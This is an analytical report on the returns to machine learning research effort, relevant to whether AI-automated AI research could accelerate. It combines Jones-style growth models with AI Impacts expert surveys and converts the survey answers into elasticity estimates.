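# Expert Judgment and Econometric Estimates of the Returns to Machine Learning Research Effort

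## What returns to research effort are, and why they matter for AI that improves AI

Returns to research effort measure how much extra progress a field gets from extra research. Economists have studied them in farming, computer chips and medicine, and for whole economies. In artificial intelligence, they measure how much faster systems would improve if a laboratory doubled its research staff, or if it gained millions of AI systems able to do a researcher's job. In the second case, better AI would increase the amount of research, which would improve AI further. Whether this feedback loop would speed up or slow down over time depends largely on the returns.

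Training a leading AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished a training run can use the same chips to run a great many copies. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, put the number at probably hundreds of thousands and expected many millions within a few years. These copies might do less work than their number suggests. If the first capable systems need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million of them would do the work of a few thousand people.

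There are two ways to estimate the returns to research effort. One is to ask researchers how much less progress their field would have made in recent years with, for example, half the staff. The other is to use records of how fast algorithms improved, how many people laboratories employed and how much they spent. The two methods may give different answers. Experts can misjudge what would have happened, and a statistical estimate can be wrong about what caused the progress, because laboratories added staff and chips while algorithms were improving.

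### Efficiency, effective compute and elasticity

Either method needs a measure of progress. The usual one is algorithmic efficiency, written A, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method matches last year's performance with half the compute, A has doubled. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The training time needed to match its accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure A doubled about every nine months. According to the paper, a fuller measure would also cover what finished models can do and account for improvements that are worth more in large training runs than in small ones.

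Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. A company that trains its next model with three times the compute, using algorithms twice as efficient, raises effective compute sixfold. By this measure, it should get the model that six times the compute would have produced with the old algorithms. Returns to research concern only the doubling in algorithmic efficiency.

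An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. If 10% more researchers make algorithms improve about 5% faster, the elasticity of speed to researchers is 0.5. Larger changes compound, so at a constant elasticity of 0.5, speed is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies speed by 1.41, increasing it tenfold multiplies speed by 3.2, and halving it reduces speed to 71% of its original level.

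### The Jones law of motion

Most models of AI research borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones devised for whole economies. Several growth models of the early 1990s implied that a larger research workforce would make an economy grow permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this, and modified the model to fit. Applied to AI, and leaving out a constant that only sets the units, his equation for new ideas is

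dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

where dA/dt is the speed at which efficiency rises and L is research effort. In this simplest version research labor is the only kind of effort, so L is a count of researchers. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, which is easier to reason about:

growth rate of A = L^λ A^(−β)

The parallel-work exponent, λ, is the elasticity of the speed of discovery with respect to research effort, for a given state of knowledge. At λ = 1, two hundred researchers make discoveries twice as fast as one hundred. One reason to expect a lower λ, given in *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004), is that some of the added researchers will duplicate what others are already doing. At λ = 0.5, going from one hundred researchers to two hundred speeds up discovery by only 41%.

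The difficulty exponent, β, measures how quickly further proportional gains in A get harder. When A doubles and effort stays constant, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(−β). At β = 1 it halves, because researchers keep adding the same absolute amount each year to an A that is now twice as large. At β = 0 a constant staff can sustain exponential growth forever. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) treats Paul Romer's earlier growth model as the special case of the Jones law where β = 0 and λ = 1. β reflects two opposing effects. Past discoveries make later researchers more productive, which lowers β, but the most obvious discoveries tend to come first, which raises it. Jones compares the second effect to fishing in a pond where each catch leaves fewer fish for the next.

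Evidence from outside AI indicates that β is positive. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured research productivity (the growth rate a field achieves per researcher) for computer chips, crops, medical treatments and American listed companies, and found it falling in almost all of them. Doubling chip density every two years, for example, came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity falls at any β above zero, so these declines don't prove that returns are low. For a self-improving system, what matters is how β compares with λ.

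The comparison falls out of the growth equation. Suppose effort grows at a steady rate g_L and efficiency has settled into steady growth at a rate g_A. The growth rate of A can stay constant only if L^λ A^(−β) stays constant, so the push from rising effort, λ × g_L, must exactly cancel the drag from rising difficulty, β × g_A. Therefore

g_A / g_L = λ / β = r

and r, the returns to research, is the number of doublings of efficiency that one doubling of effort eventually yields. The equation has a practical use as well. Anyone who knows the two growth rates can estimate r without separating λ from β, provided that progress has been roughly steady.

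The word "eventually" matters because the gain from extra effort arrives gradually. Suppose λ = 1 and β = 1, so r = 1, and take two identical laboratories whose research effort doubles every year, which makes their efficiency double every year too. One of them then doubles its staff at once, and afterwards grows its staff at the same yearly rate as the other. At first its algorithms improve twice as fast. They are 1.5 times as efficient as the other laboratory's after one year, 1.75 times after two and 1.875 times after three. This ratio approaches 2, so the extra doubling of effort eventually yields one extra doubling of efficiency, and the two laboratories end up improving at nearly the same rate again.

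How much a larger staff speeds up research therefore depends on λ in the short run and on r in the long run. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.5, r is again 1 and the lead again approaches a factor of two, but the initial jump in speed is 41% and the approach takes longer. Two people may therefore agree on r even if one expects doubling the staff to double the pace of research and the other expects it to raise the pace by about 40%.

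### When AI does the research

Suppose now that AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, an article from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, research effort equals the stock of chips multiplied by A, here the efficiency with which AI systems turn computation into research. Putting A in place of L in the growth equation gives

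growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r exceeds 1, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate. This is software-only acceleration, and taken literally, the equation implies that A reaches infinity in finite time. If r is below 1, every gain lowers the growth rate, so AI keeps improving but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time.

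Forethought illustrates the same logic with a toy case. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, because the workforce only doubles each time. If the number of papers grows by only half each time (2, then 3, then 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and just over 1 month, and the infinite series of doublings takes 8 months in total. With λ = 1, tripling the papers each time corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and growth by half corresponds to an r of about 1.7.

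Progress can be fast at first even when r is low. Forethought also considers AI systems whose first doubling of software takes a month. At r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves roughly thirtyfold in under a year. At r = 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

The initial jump in the speed of progress when many AI researchers arrive at once depends on λ. A thousandfold increase in labor would multiply the speed of progress by 1,000 if λ = 1 and by about 32 if λ = 0.5. The lower figure may be the better guide for a sudden influx, since Bloom and colleagues expect duplication to be a bigger problem when research doubles within a year than when it expands gradually.

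The threshold at r = 1 assumes, among other things, that the exponents stay constant, and Cunningham and colleagues see good reasons why they might not. Some components of AI training are close to their limits. For example, code that already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency can at most double in efficiency. An r above 1 today could therefore lead to only a temporary acceleration.

The threshold also depends on research effort rising one-for-one with A. That assumption is natural if A measures how efficiently a laboratory can run AI researchers, but less so if A measures how efficiently it can train a model, which is what most of the data record. Cunningham and colleagues therefore model the link in steps, from better algorithms to more capable AI, and then to more research effort. If a 1% gain in efficiency adds only 0.5% to research effort, progress accelerates only if r exceeds 2.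 If it adds 2%, because the AI researchers become smarter as well as more numerous, an r above 0.5 is enough.

### When experiments need chips

The discussion so far has left out the experiments AI researchers run to test their ideas. These experiments need chips, and in a software-only scenario the supply of chips is fixed. Epoch AI concedes that its simple model overstates the case for acceleration if experiments matter a great deal and better software does little to reduce the computing power they need.

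Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, build experiments into the Jones law. In place of L alone they put a research effort F that combines research labor L with experimental compute K:

F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, reflects the importance of compute, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, reflects how easily labor can replace it. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labor by σ%.

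How much additional labor helps depends on how well it can substitute for compute, as three cases show. If labor and compute are perfect substitutes, enough careful thought can make up for any missing experiment. In the intermediate Cobb-Douglas case, named after a standard production function in economics, more labor always helps, but each doubling of labor multiplies research effort by the same factor, which is less than two. Under fixed proportions, every idea needs its own allotment of compute, so researchers without chips to run their tests add nothing. The table below shows the effect of multiplying labor by 100, starting from equal amounts of labor and compute, with γ = 0.5. Its last column restates the conditions that Whitfill and Wu derive in terms of r and β.

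| Case | Research effort after a 100-fold rise in labor | Software-only acceleration requires |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes (σ → ∞) | 50.5 times as much | r > 1 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 10 times as much | (1−γ) × r > 1, here r > 2 |
| Fixed proportions (σ → 0) | unchanged | β < 0 |

The same differences appear in the labor elasticity, the percentage change in the speed of AI progress from a 1% increase in research labor with compute held fixed. If labor is the only input, this elasticity equals λ. In the Cobb-Douglas case it is (1−γ) × λ, and under fixed proportions it drops to zero once there is more labor than the available chips can support.

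Between these cases, labor eventually dominates if σ is above 1, and the condition is again r > 1, but if σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling. At σ = 0.5, for instance, the hundredfold rise in labor raises effort by a factor of 1.98, and more labor can never raise it by more than a factor of 2.

σ could plausibly be above or below 1. A larger or cleverer workforce could save compute by choosing its experiments better, designing them more carefully and learning more from small ones. Sceptics reply that even well-thought-out ideas must eventually face tests that use a lot of compute. If they are right and σ is below 1, a high r is not enough for acceleration. Acceleration would then require a negative β, meaning that proportional improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because it would allow a constant staff of human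 researchers to produce an explosion without AI.

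## Asking researchers how much each input mattered

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked researchers about the returns to their work in 2016, 2022 and 2023, as part of its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. It asked people who had recently published in leading machine learning venues how much less progress the field would have made over the past decade with, for example, fewer researchers or more expensive computers. Such estimates are known as counterfactual judgments.

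### Five imagined decades

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) used five scenarios, and the two later surveys repeated them with little change:

- Researcher effort: half as much effort goes into AI research. If there were really 1,000 researchers, respondents should imagine 500 of the same quality.
- Hardware: the cost of computing hardware falls by a factor of 5 instead of a factor of 20.
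- Training data: half as much effort goes into making training datasets larger and more available.
- Funding: academic and industry labs have half as much money, so a lab with $20 million a year gets $10 million.
- Algorithms: there is half as much progress in algorithms, which respondents could picture as conceptual insights coming half as often.

For each scenario, respondents gave the percentage by which progress in AI capabilities would have been lower. In 2016, each respondent saw three of the five scenarios, chosen at random. "Researcher effort" in the survey means only research labor, because the example counts people and leaves out their computers.

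The five cuts differ in size. The researcher scenario halves the number of researchers in every year of the decade. In the hardware scenario, a dollar buys the normal amount of computing at the start of the decade but only a quarter of the normal amount at the end. A larger answer to the hardware question therefore doesn't show that a 1% change in hardware matters more than a 1% change in the number of researchers.

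The inputs also overlap, so adding up the five answers would count some losses twice. Funding pays for researchers, chips and data, and researchers produce most of the algorithmic progress.

### What the researchers answered

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked a new sample about the same scenarios six years later. The table shows the median answers from both surveys, with the number of people who answered each question in 2016.

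| Scenario | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Answers, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 30% | 71 | 25% |
| Hardware cost falls 5-fold, not 20-fold | 50% | 64 | 60% |
| Half the effort on training data | 40% | 71 | 50% |
| Half the funding | 40% | 68 | 35% |
| Half the algorithmic progress | 50% | 59 | 50% |

The row on researcher effort bears most directly on the returns to research. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, halving that number would reduce progress by 50%. The typical respondent estimated a loss of about 25%, or a little more, and so believed the field had strongly diminishing returns to additional people.

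Some of the other medians are consistent with each other. In both years, the median loss of progress was larger for halving funding than for halving staff, as one would expect if money also buys chips. It was also larger for halving algorithmic progress than for halving the number of researchers, which makes sense if half the researchers would still have found well over half of the new methods. Oddly, the median loss in 2022 was 50% for halving the work on training data but only 35% for halving all funding, although funding pays for much of that work. Each respondent may still have been consistent, because different people were randomly assigned different questions.

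The changes between 2016 and 2022 may be noise. With 71 answers, a standard 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the 27th-lowest answer to the 45th-lowest, which covers about a quarter of the sample. When opinions vary widely, that range can easily span five or ten percentage points. The hardware question also changed slightly. In 2016 it described a twentyfold fall in cost over ten years, but the reports on the later surveys give the period only as "the last n years".

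The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents, though only some of them saw the input questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) shows their answers in a box plot but doesn't print the medians. As in 2022, the smaller fall in hardware costs had the greatest estimated effect. Halving researcher effort and halving algorithmic progress had the least, and respondents disagreed widely about every input. The journal version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) covers no surveys after 2023. It keeps the finding about hardware but no longer ranks researcher effort and algorithms last.

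All these numbers are based on what researchers believed at the time about the previous decade. The 2016 answers concern roughly 2006 to 2016, and the 2023 answers roughly 2013 to 2023. They don't cover the years since 2023, and the methods and scale of AI research have changed a great deal in that time.

Like AI Impacts, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has surveyed researchers about the importance of their inputs. Its *Compute Survey 2022* concerned the role of computing power relative to talent. CSET ran it in June and July 2022, at the same time as AI Impacts' second survey, and Micah Musser and four colleagues reported the results in 2023. Comparing talent with compute can show which of them researchers feel short of, but estimating an elasticity requires knowing how much progress would have been lost if an input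 had been cut by a given amount. CSET has released its questionnaire and analysis code, but ethics-board restrictions prevent it from releasing individual answers. AI Impacts has published its respondents' answers in anonymised form, which others can reanalyse.

### What the questions left open

The biggest weakness of the input questions is that they don't define progress. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows that respondents were to use progress "as you naturally conceive of it". Suppose a respondent to the hardware question believes that AI progress depends only on the price of computing. If progress means the amount of computing a dollar buys, a fivefold improvement instead of a twentyfold one is a loss of 75%. If progress means the number of times that amount doubles, the loss is only 46%, because there are 2.3 doublings instead of 4.3. Two people with the same beliefs about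 the world could therefore give answers 29 percentage points apart.

The median answers of 50% and 60% on hardware lie between those two values, so what they imply depends on the measure. On the first measure, they give hardware a large but partial role, while on the second they exceed the loss that would occur if cheaper hardware explained all progress. A respondent could still defend such an answer by arguing, for example, that progress builds on itself, so a slow start would have held back everything after it.

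Grace and colleagues argued in the preprint that the fairly even answers across inputs are evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress. This argument, which the journal version omits, holds only if respondents shared a measure on which 50% or 60% is well short of the maximum, and nobody knows which measure they used.

AI Impacts also did not specify what stays the same when the number of researchers falls. If the remaining 500 researchers keep all the chips, each has twice as much compute for experiments, which would reduce the loss. If the chips disappear along with the people, the loss is larger. Respondents may have imagined either case, but only answers about the first measure the labor elasticity, which is defined with compute held fixed.

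The questionnaire also included worked examples, which could have pulled answers towards particular numbers. For researcher effort, the examples were 50 and 20, and the 2016 median was 30. For hardware, they were 75 and 20, and the median was 50. The other three questions offered only 20 as an example, and their medians were 40, 40 and 50. Because the example of 20 appeared in all five questions, it can't explain why the answer on researchers was lower than the rest. The 75 may have raised the answers on hardware, but measuring by how much would require a version of the question without it.

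In 2023, Grace and colleagues also found many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, for every input, and suspected that some people had misunderstood the question. Taken literally, an answer of 0% for researcher effort means that half of the field's researchers added nothing in ten years, and an answer of 100% means that the other half would have achieved nothing without them. Some people may have reported the progress that would remain instead of the progress lost, in which case someone who believed the cut would make no difference would have answered 100%. The analysts excluded none of these answers. Extreme answers have little effect on a median if they are balanced, but they shift it if most of them lie on one side.

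The surveys left respondents little time to work through such problems. AI Impacts expected the 2016 questionnaire to take 12 minutes, and the 2023 one took an estimated 16. The questions about inputs were a small part of each. The median respondent in 2023 had also worked in their main research area for only five years, half of the decade they were judging.

Elsewhere in the surveys, the analysts could measure how much wording matters, because they put the same question to different people in different ways. Their main forecasting question was about when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, people who named the year by which this would be 50% likely put it 17 years away, while the answers of people who gave probabilities for fixed dates implied 34 years. In 2016, AI Impacts found a median of 40 years until machines could do every task, but 50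 years until they could do one of those tasks, the respondents' own job of AI researcher.

AI Impacts asked each input question in only one form, so nobody knows how much the wording affected the answers. Questions about the past may be less sensitive to wording, since respondents have more evidence to draw on. Still, even a fraction of the wording effects seen in the forecasts would outweigh the difference between 25% and 30%.

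### Who answered

In 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) drew on six publication venues, offered each participant $50, and got a 15% response rate from 18,459 working email addresses. Grace and colleagues describe these rates as normal for surveys of this size. Still, the people who answered may differ from those who didn't.

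To look for such differences, the analysts compared 369 people who responded in 2023 with 589 who didn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Most such characteristics had no significant link to respondents' views about when human-level AI would arrive or whether it would turn out well.

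These checks are reassuring about the forecasts, but they did not cover the input questions. An engineer at a company with tens of thousands of chips and an academic who shares a few may have quite different views on whether a shortage of people or of computing held the field back. The survey underrepresents engineers at such companies, whose work most resembles the research that AI systems would automate.

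### The respondents' record as forecasters

The same surveys contain predictions, and events have begun to test them. In 2023, respondents estimated when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Grace and colleagues reported a combined forecast that gave even odds of this happening within 27 years, or by about 2050. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026, three years after the survey.

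How fully the proof meets the milestone depends on how much people contributed, because the milestone requires AI to pick a problem from a list and solve it without more human input. The 27-year figure comes from fitting a curve to each respondent's answers and averaging the curves, and AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* describes both steps as involving several judgement calls. A forecast of even odds by 2050 also leaves some chance of success by 2026. Even so, three years is so far from 27 that respondents almost certainly underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics.

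Another group of experts made a similar mistake about programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system's score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of those problems soon after the survey closed. The benchmark's problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

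But researchers haven't always expected progress to be slow. For 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in all three AI Impacts surveys, respondents to the later surveys gave later dates than the 2016 respondents. Opinion can also change quickly. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which respondents thought it 50% likely that machines could do every task moved only from 2061 to 2060. It then moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047, in the year after ChatGPT launched.

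Researchers who badly misjudged the future could still be right about the past, because the two tasks require different knowledge. To predict when AI will prove a famous theorem, a researcher needs to know how hard the theorem is, how much money and computing companies will devote to AI, and how strongly progress responds to both. Only the last of these matters for judging what half as many researchers would have achieved.

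A researcher who understands the returns to research perfectly can still make a large forecasting error. Suppose that r, the returns to research, is 1 and that she knows this. She expects effort to double every three years, but it doubles every year. Once growth is steady, she predicts a fourfold gain in efficiency over six years, and the real gain is 64-fold. Her forecast is wrong by a factor of 16 because she misjudged spending and hiring, but her answer about halving the number of researchers could still be exactly right.

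Another researcher might make the same poor forecast because he underestimates the returns themselves. His answer about the past would then be too low as well. Both researchers predict slow progress, so we can't tell from a late forecast which of them is typical. A late forecast alone is therefore no reason to raise or lower the median of 25% or 30%.

One disadvantage of counterfactual judgments is that nobody can score them. A researcher who predicts that a theorem will take 27 years to prove eventually learns the answer and can adjust. But no one can observe 2013 to 2023 with half as many researchers, so a respondent who badly misjudges the returns may never find out.

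## Turning a survey answer into an elasticity

The survey medians for halving the number of researchers, 30% in 2016 and 25% in 2022, must be converted to elasticities to be comparable with estimates from historical data. AI Impacts did not publish such a conversion, so the ones below are this report's own calculations.

The result depends on whether ideas get harder to find and on what counts as 25% less progress, neither of which the questionnaire specified. Depending on what one assumes, an answer of 25% can imply returns to research, r, anywhere from 0.4 upwards, with no limit.

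### If ideas do not get harder to find

The simplest assumption is that the speed of progress is proportional to L^λ and that nothing else affects it. In the Jones law, this means setting the difficulty exponent, β, to zero. Halving the number of researchers then multiplies speed by 0.5^λ in every year, so the whole decade yields 0.5^λ times as much progress. For a loss of 25%,

0.5^λ = 0.75, so λ = ln 0.75 / ln 0.5 = 0.42

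A loss of 30% gives λ = 0.51. On these figures, doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by 33% or 43%, and ten times as many would speed it up by a factor of 2.6 or 3.3.

Grace and colleagues say the input questions are about the rate of progress, which fits this interpretation. But the question itself asked how much less progress respondents would expect "to have seen" by the end of the decade.

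A λ of 0.42 is low compared with other estimates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests, as a conservative estimate, that a hundredfold increase in research effort over one year would speed up research about 30-fold. That corresponds to a λ of 0.74, at which halving the number of researchers would slow progress by 40%. The same work cites evidence from Jones and Williams that λ is above 0.5, and an argument by Ekerdt and Wu that about half of the apparent duplication is a decline in researchers' average ability as a field expands. AI Impacts excluded this decline in ability by telling respondents to imagine remaining researchers "of the same quality", so the λ implied by their answers should have been higher than one measured from historical headcounts.

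If respondents imagined removing the chips along with the people, 0.42 is λ, but if they imagined leaving the chips in place, it is only the labor elasticity. The funding medians of 40% and 35% offer a rough way to separate λ from the labor elasticity, since the same arithmetic turns them into elasticities of 0.74 and 0.62. In the Cobb-Douglas case, if money buys only researchers and experimental compute and respondents left the chips in place, labor accounts for 70% of the combined effect in 2016 and 67% in 2022. But laboratories also spend money on data and on training their final models, so labor's true share of research effort could be quite different.

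An elasticity based on halving the workforce may also be a poor guide to enlarging it. At λ = 0.42, a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress 18 times as fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this kind of extrapolation is implausible because it assumes that every doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. In one of their two models, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, Whitfill and Wu estimate that labor and compute are strong complements, with σ close to zero. If so, halving a workforce that is just large enough to use its chips would slow research considerably, while doubling it would add almost nothing.

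Setting β to zero implies a strong prospect of software-only acceleration, even though the low λ might suggest that respondents saw little. Without rising difficulty, r is infinite for any positive λ. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) describes the standard equation with β above zero, and evidence from other industries also suggests that β is positive.

### If ideas get harder to find

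With a positive β, the cost of halving research effort depends on how much progress the field made during the decade. The Jones law, dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β), is easier to use if both sides are multiplied by βA^(β−1), which gives

d(A^β)/dt = β L^λ

The right-hand side no longer contains A, so the contributions of successive years add up. A^β grows with cumulative research, net of duplication (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*).

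Set A to 1 at the start and suppose that it actually grew at an average rate g for T years. A^β then rose from 1 to e^(βgT), so research added e^(βgT) − 1. Halving effort in every year multiplies this addition by 0.5^λ. Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives the gain that the smaller workforce would have achieved:

gain in ln A = (1/β) ln(1 + 0.5^λ (e^(βgT) − 1))

The actual gain was gT. The formula doesn't depend on the timing of hiring, such as whether the field grew steadily or in bursts.

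Suppose that efficiency triples every year, a common estimate for language models, and that λ = β = 0.6, so r = 1. Over ten years, e^(βgT) is 3^6, or 729. Since 0.5^0.6 is 0.66, A^β reaches only about 481 with half as many researchers. ln A then rises by 10.3 instead of 11.0, so halving the number of researchers reduces the field's algorithmic progress by only about 6%.

The loss is small because the smaller workforce soon recovers most of its speed. At first it improves algorithms 34% more slowly than the full workforce would. But slower progress leaves more easy ideas to find, so the gap shrinks to 21% after one year, 12% after two and 2% after five. By the end of the decade, the smaller workforce's algorithms are half as efficient as the full workforce's would have been. The full workforce would have doubled efficiency almost 16 times by then, so being one doubling behind amounts to a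 delay of less than eight months.

A 25% loss would put it four doublings behind. In the long run, halving effort puts it r doublings behind, which suggests an r near 4. The exact formula gives a higher r, 4.5 if λ = 1 and 7.3 if λ = 0.6, because at such a low β the full effect takes more than ten years to appear. The published central estimates that Tadepalli collects lie between 0.8 and 4.

Slower growth in efficiency brings the survey answer closer to those estimates. Cunningham and colleagues list measurements of this growth from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, which differ in the period, the scale of training and the parts of AI development they cover. The table applies the formula to each, with λ = β = 0.6 in the second column.

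| Yearly growth in efficiency | Loss from halving effort if r = 1 | r needed for a 25% loss, λ = 1 | r needed for a 25% loss, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 15.3% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 2.5-fold | 7.5% | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| 3-fold | 6.3% | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| 3.5-fold | 5.5% | 5.1 | 8.3 |
| 10-fold | 3.0% | 9.4 | 15.2 |

At 1.5-fold growth a year, the decade contains only about six doublings, so losing one has a larger effect. The 2022 median then implies an r of about 2 or 3, which is high but within the published range.

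In an ordinary industry, allowing for rising difficulty would barely change the result. If efficiency grew by 2% a year, with λ = β = 0.6, halving effort for a decade would reduce progress by 33%, compared with 34% if ideas never got harder, because difficulty changes little over ten years of slow growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that economists have validated these models at growth rates of a few percent a year. The large gap between 6% and 34% therefore comes from applying the Jones law to growth far faster than any at which it has been validated.

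A further difficulty is that AI Impacts asked about progress in AI capabilities, which come from larger training runs as well as better algorithms. One measure of capability is the time horizon, developed by the evaluation organisation METR, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Tadepalli uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons. If that share applied to the survey's decade, halving the number of researchers would reduce overall progress by about 3% at r = 1, with tripling each year. Even with β at zero and λ at its usual maximum of 1, halving the number of researchers would halve algorithmic progress and reduce the total by 23%, so no value of r could produce a loss of 25%.

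### How the unit of progress changes the answer

The previous calculation expresses each loss as a share of the doublings achieved, which is how economists usually treat growth, but respondents may have counted differently. When r = 1, halving the number of researchers makes algorithms half as efficient after ten years as they would otherwise have been. Two respondents who agree on that outcome will report different losses if one counts doublings (6%) and the other compares final efficiencies (50%).

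AI Impacts' example for the hardware question, which gives an answer of 75%, compares final amounts. If a respondent applied the same method to algorithmic efficiency and answered 25% for researchers, their answer would imply that 0.5^r = 0.75, so r = 0.42. This equals the earlier value of λ, but here it describes long-run returns, and it is well below the threshold of 1 for software-only acceleration.

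Respondents might also have thought about what AI systems can do. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how the time horizon depends on training compute. It compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms barely vary, and finds that 1% more compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%. Halving algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as halving training compute, so it shortens the time horizon by 27%. That is almost exactly the loss respondents expected from halving the number of researchers.

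The next table shows what the two medians imply under each interpretation. The row on doublings assumes that efficiency triples every year and that "progress" means only algorithmic progress. Each range in that row goes from the value for λ = 1 to the value for λ = 0.6.

| Meaning of "less progress" | 25% less implies | 30% less implies |
|---|---|---|
| Lower speed, with ideas no harder to find | λ = 0.42, r infinite | λ = 0.51, r infinite |
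| Fewer doublings of efficiency | r = 4.5 to 7.3 | r = 6.1 to 17.6 |
| Shorter time horizon at the end | r = 0.9 | r = 1.1 |
| Lower efficiency at the end | r = 0.42 | r = 0.51 |

The survey data give no reason to prefer one row over the others. The difference between the 2016 and 2022 medians matters little except in the row on doublings. There, 30% is close to the highest loss that λ = 0.6 allows (34%), so a small change in the answer has a very large effect on r.

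### Do the separate answers fit together?

The survey's other questions can be used to test whether respondents were counting doublings. Doublings of effective compute are the sum of doublings of training compute and doublings of algorithmic efficiency. If the two were independent and algorithms contributed 60% of the total, halving algorithmic progress would remove 30% of the doublings, and halving the growth of compute would remove 20%. Whatever the shares, the two reductions can add up to at most 50%. But the median reductions for hardware and algorithms add up to 100% in 2016 and 110% in 2022.

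The medians come from overlapping groups of people, so their sum need not match anyone's beliefs. In 2016, for example, medians of 50% on both questions would be just possible if half the field credited all progress to hardware and the other half credited it all to algorithms. The 2022 answers are harder to explain this way. At least half of those who answered the hardware question put the loss at 60% or more. Even someone who counts doublings and thinks hardware explains everything should answer only 46%, or 50% if they relied on the questionnaire's remark that costs fell "around half as far on a log scale".

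One possible reply is that hardware and algorithms are not independent, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues build a model around this link. They assume that:

- the time horizon depends on effective compute;
- algorithms improve according to the Jones law, with experimental compute as the only research input;
- training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate.

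Once growth is steady, algorithmic efficiency grows r times as fast as experimental compute. Halving compute growth also halves efficiency growth, so the time horizon doubles half as often. In this model, a respondent can credit algorithms with much of the progress and still answer 50% for a halving of compute growth.

Adding human researchers changes the result little. Whitfill and colleagues consider a Cobb-Douglas version in which the number of staff grows 1.6-fold a year regardless of compute. With a labor weight of 0.67 and an r of 0.95, they find that halving compute growth reduces growth in the time horizon by about 45%. Recalculating with a labor weight of either 0.67 or 0.33, and a range of plausible growth rates for compute, gives reductions between 42% and 47%.

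The link between inputs explains only some of the excess in the survey answers. In the version without labor, an r of 0.95 means that algorithms contribute 49% of progress, so halving algorithmic progress while compute grows normally would reduce total progress by 24%. Adding the 50% for compute gives 74%, well short of the 100% or 110% in the surveys. A higher r makes algorithms more important and raises the sum, but it would reach 100% only if algorithms provided all progress and compute provided all algorithms.

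Cunningham and colleagues give an example of a different link, in which better algorithms help only as long as training compute keeps pace with them. If both grow equally fast, halving the growth of compute reduces the number of capability doublings by 50%, and halving the growth of algorithms reduces it by 25%. The two reductions again add up to about 75%.

The evidence for Whitfill and colleagues' model is also incomplete. Their comparison of Llama and Qwen models examines how training compute affects the time horizon when algorithms stay the same. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explains 91% of the remaining variation in the time horizon, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently the developers used their compute. This supports their treatment of training, but it doesn't test whether more experiments produce better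 algorithms. They adopt that assumption because they find it plausible and it simplifies the model, and they acknowledge that it rules out software-only acceleration from the start.

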